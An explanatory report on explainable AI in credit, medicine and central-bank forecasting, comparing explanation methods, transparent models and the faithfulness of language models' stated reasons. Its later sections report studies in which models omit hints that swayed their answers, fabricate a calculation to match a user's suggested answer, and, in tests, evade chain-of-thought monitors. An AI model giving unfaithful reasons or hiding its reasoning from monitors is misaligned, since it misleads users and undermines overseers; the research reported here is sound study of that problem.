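Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on consumer credit in *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note. They asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as five loan applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each, and paid them for every correct answer. Two decisions were right. The other three were wrongful rejections, one caused by incorrect data and two by faults in the algorithm's reasoning. In those two cases, the algorithm rejected one applicant with an income of £180,000 on the basis of debt collection records alone, and ignored another applicant's income of £280,000.

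Everyone saw the applicant's details and one of four explanations. The simplest listed the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. Another showed only the inputs the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction, much like a chart of SHAP values. A third combined elements of both, and the last added the exact decision rule. The table gives the results for the data list and, for each of the other explanations, the difference from those results in percentage points.

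| Result | Data list | Importance of inputs | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged a rejection based on incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged reliance on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged neglect of a relevant input | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

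People who saw more of the algorithm's reasoning accepted its faults more often. When it relied too heavily on one input, 23% of those with the data list let the decision stand, compared with 41% of those who also saw the rule. Yet people with the fuller explanations felt more confident. Belton and colleagues suggest that a stated rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether the rule is sensible, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

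The small gain in spotting incorrect data gives some support to defenders of explanations. A wrong entry, such as a debt collection record that the applicant never had, is easier to spot in a short list of the inputs that affected the decision. But nine in ten people found that error even with the data list.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether explanations are better than none. For the two faults in reasoning, the "right" answer came from the researchers' own predictions about who would miss a payment, so someone who accepted the rejection of a rich applicant with debt collection records might have had a defensible reason. The comparison between explanations is still fair, because everybody judged the same cases.

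### What the wider research shows

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. In one comparison, with 4,589 participants, people did better with AI advice and an explanation than with no help. In another, with 7,706 participants, people given advice with an explanation did only a little better than those given advice alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

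Haag also found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average. Contributions, counterfactuals and similar past examples all had roughly the same effect, with no significant difference between them, but an average over many tasks could hide cases in which one type of explanation suits a task especially well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, and that researchers should measure both how confident people feel and whether they recover from a model's errors.

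A model's confidence may matter more than its explanations. Cau and Spano studied accuracy and over-reliance in two tasks, loan approval and job candidate screening, with explanations of either single decisions or the whole model. In both tasks, the strongest predictor was the AI's confidence in its answer. This is mildly encouraging for the ECB's practice of showing a range of possible inflation rates, if the range is reliable.

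Explanations may help more when people can learn from the results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies that compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations, a unit based on how much performance normally varies. When they received both explanations and correct answers, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero.

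This may be because feedback lets people learn when a model's reasons are a good sign. But only 24 of the 370 results came from studies with both explanations and feedback, and no study experimentally varied the feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. And in the flat-price experiments, feedback on the true prices of ten ordinary flats did not prepare participants for a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

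Central bank staff who use a model to forecast inflation three months ahead can compare its explanations with the outcome only four times a year. A participant in a typical study judges about 30 cases in one session, and staff would need more than seven years to see that many. Most of those years might also be ordinary ones, in which staff would learn little about the model's explanations in an energy crisis.

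## Would a transparent model do as well?

A model simple enough to read needs no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) therefore argues for using transparent models in decisions that can seriously harm somebody, such as in medicine, criminal justice and lending. Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University who builds such models. Her argument depends on whether post hoc explanations of black boxes are as unreliable as she believes, and on whether transparent models are accurate enough to replace black boxes.

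### Rudin's argument

Rudin writes that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched a black box in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and people could use it instead. A simpler explanation must therefore disagree with the black box somewhere. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected cannot tell whether her case is one of those.

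Even an explanation that reproduces every output of a model may not be faithful to how the model works. Suppose a model uses age and past offences to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. In American data both inputs are correlated with race, so a rule based on race could match the model's predictions quite well, even though the model never uses race.

This part of the argument is narrower than it seems, because it applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. The statement "the forecast would have been below 2.5% if wage growth had been 3.2%" describes very little of a model's behaviour, but it can be exactly true, and an economist can check it by running the model. Rudin separately objects that partial explanations often leave out what matters. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog that look almost the same, although one is for the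 label "Siberian husky" and the other is for "transverse flute".

Her other main premise is that black boxes are often no more accurate than transparent models. She limits this mostly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table with columns for age, income and debt. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Understanding the results helped much more, because it let the team correct the data and drop false assumptions.

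Rudin also compares COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict rearrest, with a learned model of three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two were about equally accurate, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain an error. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if it were not secret. The comparison is therefore better evidence against paying for a secret formula than against using complex learned models.

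Rudin concludes that people should use models they can understand for high-stakes decisions. She accepts that these models take more computing and expertise to build, and that some task might require a black box, but she had not yet come across such a task.

### How an additive model works

The transparent model that comes up most often in this debate is the generalised additive model. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

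g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here β₀ is a starting value, fᵢ is the curve for input xᵢ, and g converts the outcome to a scale on which the curves' contributions can be added. Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. For a probability p, g is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so the sum can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1.

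*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fitted such a model to the risk of dying from pneumonia. The model's starting value is about −2.2, or a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If a patient's other inputs add nothing, the total is −0.85 and the risk is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, age subtracts 0.27, and the risk is 19%.

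To check the model, a doctor considers whether each curve makes medical sense. The curve for age is flat up to 50 and then rises, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement or a change of health insurance. Above age 100 the risk appears to fall, but the error bars are wide because there are few such patients, so Caruana and colleagues suspect that the fall is not real. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, and the data turned out to contain no rates between 40 and 120 because all normal rates had been recorded as zero.

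A sum of separate curves cannot represent an input whose effect depends on another input. The researchers therefore added ten terms that each combine two inputs, and a reader can view each term as a coloured map. One map shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The pneumonia data came from an American project in the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear formula for the log odds.

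Another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients with asthma, whose low death rate depended on that treatment.

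Caruana and colleagues are sure the neural networks learned the same pattern. The project team could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma data. But it worried more about similar patterns it did not know about, perhaps one for pregnant women, so it chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

The 2015 additive model, trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352, learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The original project had not noticed these two patterns. The additive model's AUC was 0.858, higher than that of a random forest (0.846), boosted trees (0.849) or logistic regression (0.843).

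A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it, but the data do not show how high the risk should be, because few patients with asthma went without intensive care. Retraining the model without asthma as an input might not be enough either, because another input, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect. The right repair also depends on the model's purpose. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) called the original model good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. Like a faithful explanation, a readable curve describes the model but does not show what causes what.

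The case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal faults nobody was looking for. It is weaker evidence against post hoc explanations, because methods such as SHAP did not exist in the 1990s. A chart of Shapley values might well have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, held a competition in explaining black-box models. It supplied about 10,000 homeowners' applications for a line of credit, each with 23 inputs. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain the predictions. According to Rudin, FICO told them to build a black box first, but at least two teams submitted transparent models instead.

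Rudin's team built an additive model with ten small scores, such as one for the length of a person's credit history. The team forced some of the model's curves to go in only one direction, so that a longer credit history, for example, could never count against an applicant. The original inputs were numbers, and the team also tried cutting them into ranges, such as "below 64". *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares the model with others.

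| Model | Accuracy, original inputs | Accuracy, ranges | AUC, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model with ten scores | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Best neural network | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

Preparing the inputs well mattered more than the choice between most of these models. The additive model's lead over XGBoost is much smaller than the variation between test samples, so it is fair to conclude that they did equally well. The people who designed the additive model also produced this result themselves, using data on which nobody could predict much better than 74%.

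A team from IBM used only two rules with three conditions each. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), the rules were 72% accurate and took first place after data scientists had tested the explanations. (Rudin's team received a separate recognition award.) But when Chen and colleagues tested the method behind the rules, its AUC was only 0.62. A lender that wants to rank applicants by risk, not just divide them into two groups, would lose a lot by using this method.

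### Larger comparisons

Results from one competition may not carry over to other data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews 143 papers with results for 430 data sets and finds no significant average difference in accuracy between the two. This supports Rudin, but many of the networks were plain, older types, and the review calls for comparisons with modern methods.

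*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 data sets, selected from 1,053 because they represented real tasks. One of the models, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), is a modern additive model that builds its curves from many small trees. *TabArena* ranks the models by Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven.

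| Model | Rating with default settings | Rating when tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1569 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1532 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1229 | 1446 |
| EBM (additive model) | 1202 | 1292 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1201 |

With default settings, the EBM was about as good as the neural network and both kinds of boosted trees. It fell behind when Erickson and colleagues tried 200 settings for each model and combined the best versions. The tuned network's rating was 277 points higher than the EBM's, which means that it should win on about 83% of data sets. Ratings are based on wins, not their size, but the researchers also report that the best model's error on each data set was on average 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 6.4% lower than the network's. This suggests that the network's errors were roughly 9% lower than the EBM's, which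 would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.82.

Neural models have since widened their lead. The newest, called foundation models, are trained in advance on a huge number of tables and can then make predictions for a new table with little or no further training. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, 2026) tested 13 models on 19 data sets. The best foundation model had a rating of 1503, compared with 554 for logistic regression and 527 for XGBoost. The benchmark comes from a consultancy, and it includes no modern additive model, so it does not measure the gap between foundation models and a good transparent model. But Rudin's claim that algorithms tend to perform similarly on structured data is harder to defend than it was in 2018.

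The best readable method also depends on the task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, generally did best at predicting a number, but no method was consistently ahead at choosing between two classes. A firm that tries only one readable model may therefore wrongly conclude that readable models do badly.

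A separate curve for each input is not enough to predict bicycle hire, for example. Demand peaks at eight in the morning on working days but not on Sundays, and a single curve for the hour has to cover both kinds of day. In tests reported in *BAM* (Koike, 2026), adding pairs of inputs to an EBM with separate curves reduced its typical error from 100 to 49.

### Many models can fit equally well

Rudin offers a reason why an accurate simple model may often exist. She calls the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one the "Rashomon set", after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the data are limited or noisy, this set can be large and varied, and a large set is more likely to contain a simple model.

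Suppose wage growth and firms' price expectations have always moved together. Let w and e be the number of points by which each is above its average. These four inflation models then fit the past equally well:

| Model | Forecast if w = 1 and e = 1 | Forecast if w = 1 and e = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 0.8w | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 + 0.8e | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 2 + 0.4w + 0.4e | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 2 + 0.8w + 3w(w − e) | 2.8% | 5.8% |

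An economist who picks the first model loses no accuracy on past data. An algorithm that selected only for accuracy might just as well have returned the last one, so getting a complicated model from it does not show that the problem required one.

The argument makes a simple model likely but not certain, and Rudin presents it as a theory. It also creates a difficulty for people who read models, because the first two formulas are equally easy to read but explain inflation differently. Their predictions differ as soon as wages and expectations stop moving together. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) reports that four kinds of additive model differed by less than 0.2% in average AUC across ten data sets, so accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer one set of curves to another. Rudin regards this freedom to choose as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes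 sense to them, but they may also pick the one that confirms what they already believe.

### Building economics into the model

Simple models face a particular problem in economics. Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025), in *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, a Bank of England working paper, point out that models with few inputs often forecast the economy worse than models with many. Because economic indicators move together, it is also hard to find a short list that stays the same over time. They therefore recommend keeping many inputs but sorting them into blocks that an economist would recognise:

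forecast = f₁(block 1) + f₂(block 2) + … + f_p(block p).

Inputs can interact in complicated ways within a block but not across blocks, so a reader can see what each block contributes to the forecast without computing Shapley values.

One such model, which Buckmann and colleagues built for UK inflation, has five blocks: a trend informed by inflation expectations, domestic demand, global demand, domestic supply and global supply. Demand and supply are hard to separate because both affect output and prices. When people want to spend more, output and prices rise together, but when energy becomes scarce, prices rise while output falls. The researchers therefore restricted the model so that stronger economic activity can only raise the inflation forecast in a demand block and only lower it in a supply block. The computer then trains up to 200 small trees for each block, taking the other blocks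 into account.

In an invented example, the model might split a month's 3.9% inflation into 2.3 points from the trend, 0.4 from domestic demand, 0.1 from global demand, 0.2 from domestic supply and 0.9 from global supply. A rate-setter could see at once that supply accounts for 1.1 of the 1.6 points above the trend.

The model's results are plausible. In them, demand lowered inflation during the global financial crisis, and supply lowered it when energy prices fell and trade expanded. The model attributes the recent surge to strong supply effects, some extra demand and a rise in the trend. In forecasting tests it did as well as a random forest and ordinary boosted trees, so its structure did not make it less accurate.

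A similar model for US inflation, Philippe Goulet Coulombe's Neural Phillips Curve, uses a separate neural network for each block. Buckmann and Potjagailo report that it beat all its competitors after 2020. But in the later comparison by Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, a network with this kind of structure did worse than a simple formula once the test included 2020.

Restrictions like these can improve a forecast. A flexible model trained on only a few decades of data easily picks up accidental patterns, and a rule that demand cannot lower inflation excludes some of them. Buckmann and Potjagailo still consider it an open question how additive models compare with black boxes in economic forecasting. The ECB's random forest did little better than linear models, which suggests that a central bank may not lose much accuracy by using a transparent model.

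These models are only partly transparent, however. Each block is still a small black box of up to 200 trees or several layers of a network. Buckmann and Potjagailo suggest using Shapley values to look inside. The economists also name the blocks, and if they put an indicator in the wrong one, the chart will be wrong but just as easy to read.

### Images, long models and small gains

Transparent models have the least to offer for images and text. A single pixel or word means little by itself, so a separate curve for each would be useless. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with examples it has learned. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of particular sparrows in its training data. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. But a deep network that people can't read still determines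 what counts as similar. None of her examples shows how to build a readable model that writes or summarises text.

Even a model with a readable form can be too long to read. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs. Their additive model was about as accurate as boosted trees (AUC 0.783 versus 0.784), but it had more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting the terms by their effect on each patient, since usually fewer than 100 matter. That helps a doctor with one patient, but someone looking for another problem like the asthma one would have to check thousands of curves.

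The curves can also be hard to read. Koike argues that the curves in standard additive models are often so irregular that an expert cannot check them, and proposes a model made of 15 smooth hills and valleys. It was about as accurate as models with a separate curve for each variable, but usually less accurate than models with unrestricted pairs of variables. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out what supposedly readable models would predict. Participants made more mistakes as the number of steps in the calculation grew.

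People may also fail to use a model they can read. In the experiments on flat prices and loan decisions, people who saw a model's coefficients or its exact rule were often worse at catching its mistakes. The participants were members of the public with a few minutes for each case. The pneumonia researchers were experts looking for faults, and reading the model helped them. The experiments are therefore a reason not to rely on customers to check a readable model, but they provide little evidence about whether a bank's own validators could.

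Rudin's evidence for transparent models is strongest for tables with a few dozen meaningful inputs and an outcome that nobody can predict well, such as a missed payment. Black boxes have the strongest evidence behind them when the data are images or text, or when a firm working with tables has the data and time to tune a complex model.

A small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot in such cases. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and loses £6,000 on each default. A black box that lowers the default rate from 3.0% to 2.9% prevents 100 defaults and saves £600,000. In medicine, greater accuracy may save lives. The doctors who rejected the neural network in the 1990s avoided a known danger, but they also gave up a model that was much more accurate on one data set, and nobody knows how many patients it might have helped.

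Rudin has proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A regulator would find this hard to enforce, because somebody would have to decide whether a model with 4,000 terms counts as readable. Her weaker proposal, which is more practical, would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The lender could then show that its black box saves £600,000, and a supervisor could ask whether that justifies refusing people loans for reasons that nobody can fully check.

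## Can a language model explain its own advice?

Unlike a random forest, a large language model can produce an explanation in fluent English when asked why it recommended a rate cut. But the explanation is useful only if it is faithful, meaning the stated reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its neural network uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. After "The committee should", it might give "cut" 50%, "hold" 35% and "raise" 10%. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, including plenty of economic commentary, and then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Once "cut" is in the text, a paragraph about slowing wage growth is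 a likely continuation. If the program had happened to pick "raise", the same network might have written an equally fluent paragraph about energy prices.

If a language model writes its reasons after its recommendation, those reasons cannot have produced the recommendation, though they may still correctly describe what did. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, a series of steps leading to the answer. These steps can affect the answer because the network uses them as input when it writes the answer. But the network's internal calculations may favour one answer before the first step appears.

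### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by adding something to the prompt that sways its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a bias in the prompt, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' written reasoning gave other reasons for the answers.

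Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extended the test to reasoning models in 2025. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed chain of thought may still omit something that influenced the answer.

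Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate depended on the hint. It also varied by model, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size.

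| What the hint told the model | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data include this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The first two hints are the closest to what a central bank's staff might type. Staff could easily tell a model what it recommended last month, or what the governor thinks.

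Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and in none of the final answers.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of judging the same cases raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a looser standard for what counts as a mention, and that the model may have changed. The higher rates in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that models have become more faithful.

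A low rate shows that the reasoning often leaves out something that affected the answer, but the steps the model did write may still have influenced it too. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a few answers may have switched to the hinted option by chance.

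Even if a model usually mentioned the planted hints it used, that would not show that it can explain its advice on interest rates. A planted hint is one sentence and easy to mention, but an interest-rate recommendation may depend on dozens of figures, and nobody has a list of the ones that mattered.

### Do the reasons predict the next answer?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations without planting anything. They argued that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second language model then predicts the first one's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured

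gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanations of its own answers helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its workings that an outside observer lacks.

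However, between 5 and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

An economist can check a recommendation in the same way. If a model's stated reason for recommending a rate cut is low wage growth, but it still recommends the cut when she enters a higher figure, she has grounds to doubt the explanation.

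### Newer models may need fewer written steps

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. None had reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Davies and Bearman think one test is not enough, because reasoning can mislead in different ways. It may justify an answer the model had already settled on, which researchers can detect by planting hints. It may also accompany a calculation it does not describe, so researchers change or delete steps and check whether the answer gets worse. The choice of words may also carry hidden information, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning should make the answers worse.

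OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. If a model can reach a recommendation without written steps, the steps it does write are weaker evidence of how it got there. OpenAI also noted that its evidence of Astra evading monitors came largely from tests in which the model was instructed to do so. In Anthropic's own scores, by contrast, its more powerful models produce unfaithful reasoning less often, though they still produce some.

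### Finding features in the network

Researchers can also compare a model's stated reason with what happens inside the network. This is difficult because, as with Pomerleau's steering network, a single unit rarely has a single meaning. Language models seem to represent more concepts than they have units, so each concept is spread over many units.

Suppose that two units represent three topics: oil as (1, 0), wages as (0, 1) and rents as (0.7, 0.7). When the units' activity is (0.7, 0.7), the text might be about rents, or about oil and wages together. Since most passages concern only a few of the many possible topics, the simpler reading is more likely. A sparse autoencoder applies this idea to a real network. It is a second, separate network that learns a long list of patterns, called features, and uses as few of them as possible to rebuild the activity of the first. As *Beyond the Black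 Box* (2025) explains in an account for finance, training minimises an error term plus a penalty:

‖x − x′‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where x is the original activity, x′ is the rebuilt version, and ‖h‖₁ is the total strength of the features used. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example, both readings rebuild the activity exactly, but rents alone has a total strength of 1, compared with 1.4 for oil and wages. The autoencoder therefore picks rents. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

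A list of active features does not show how the network gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) addresses this by replacing part of the network with a more readable substitute built from similar features. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature adds to later ones and keep the strongest connections. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps from the prompt to the next token. Because the substitute may work differently from the original, the graph is only a hypothesis. The researchers test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

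In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

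When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to add 36 and 59, it correctly answered 95. The attribution graph showed two main routes from the numbers to the answer. The first went from features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" to a feature for sums near 92. The second went from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

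The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph for this longer conversation showed the same two routes as before.

An experiment in a different setting supports the graph. Given a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959, the model predicts that the volume appeared in 1995. It uses the same feature for adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

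Lindsey and colleagues think the model's explanation doesn't match how it adds because it learned to add and to explain addition differently. Training on correct answers produced the two routes it uses to add, while its explanation imitates the explanations people write. People also often explain a choice by giving reasons that would normally justify it.

The wrong explanation did no harm here, because the sum was right. Another example is more worrying for anyone who wants advice. The model had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and then multiply by 5. The user said they had already got 4 as the answer. According to the graph, the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation consistently ended at the new one. An economist who mentions the rate she expects a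 model to recommend may get a calculation that someone could mistake for independent support.

### How much the graphs explain

These examples are successes that the researchers chose to report. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute for a smaller test model predicted the same next token as that model in only 50% of cases, although they had left out the easiest cases. The graphs also do not explain attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words to draw on, so they cannot show why the model used the suggested answer of 4.

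The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, and the papers for a rate-setting meeting contain many thousands of words.

Researchers have started to use sparse autoencoders on economic forecasts. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) selects the features with an economic meaning from a list of 131,072 and uses them to break down a language model's macroeconomic forecasts. It also changes the strength of features to study an error in forecasting Treasury bills during the 2008 crisis. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) does something similar with features that represent time.

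Other researchers have applied the method to models that forecast from series of numbers instead of text. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) found that the features that most affected the forecasts of a model called Chronos were in the middle layers of its encoder, the part that reads the past data. Removing features from the last layer, where they had the richest meanings, improved the forecasts. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) found that even large changes to the main features of another forecasting model barely changed its output. An economist could therefore find a feature that responds to oil shocks, for example, and wrongly conclude that the forecast depends on it. *TSAE* (October 2026) still describes this use of sparse autoencoders as underexplored.

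### Forecasts of a past the model has read about

Economists usually test a forecasting model on past data, but a language model's training data may already include the outcomes. Suppose an economist asks a model trained on data up to 2023 to forecast US inflation a year ahead, as if it were March 2021. If it answers 8% and writes a paragraph about supply shortages, it may be recalling the published figure rather than forecasting it, in which case the stated reasons played no part in the answer.

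Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked a language model for specific past values of economic and financial variables. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), it often reproduced values almost exactly when they dated from before its training data ended. Neither hiding identifying details nor telling the model to ignore later information prevented this. Following that instruction also requires the model to identify when each figure was released. A Federal Reserve study cited in *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) found that models recall release dates only roughly, sometimes with errors of several days.

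The safest test is to have a model forecast figures that nobody has published yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 US indicators released between December 2025 and May 2026. Four language models with web search produced a new estimate every hour until the official release. When a model continued for five days after the release, its estimates jumped to the published figure. In a test on past data, those estimates could have counted as excellent forecasts.

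The researchers compared the models with the consensus, the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists. They translated each forecast into a predicted movement in share prices after the release, so that errors in the figures that matter most to markets counted most. If C is the sum of squared errors for the consensus and M is the sum for the model, the score is

(C − M) / (C + M).

A score of zero means a tie. GPT-5 scored 0.004, so its squared errors were about 0.8% smaller than the consensus's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other three models did somewhat worse. Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the release, which probably pulls all the scores towards zero.

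Tying with professional forecasters is a good result, and the models could not have done it by recalling memorised outcomes. But they were weakest on the figures a central bank needs most. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. In a simulated betting market on consumer price inflation, the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's forecast and the Bloomberg consensus both beat all four models.

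Hourly estimates also give some evidence of what moved a forecast, without relying on the model's stated reasons. On 8 April 2026, GPT-5's estimate of March inflation rose from about 2.7% to 3%. On the same day, an official report showed that petrol stocks had fallen more than expected, and the Federal Reserve published minutes containing a warning of higher inflation. The timing fits either document as the cause. To distinguish their effects, somebody would have to run the model again with one of them withheld.

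### When the vendor controls the model

A central bank that rents a language model can do only some of these checks. Training a sparse autoencoder or drawing an attribution graph requires the network's weights, which vendors of closed models do not release. Even the test for memorised outcomes in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* requires the model's probabilities for possible answers, and a vendor may not provide them.

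The vendor may also withhold the full chain of thought. Davies and Bearman explain that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But an economist who sees only the final answer may miss the part where the model mentions what influenced it, as happened with most of the planted hints in Young's keyword count.

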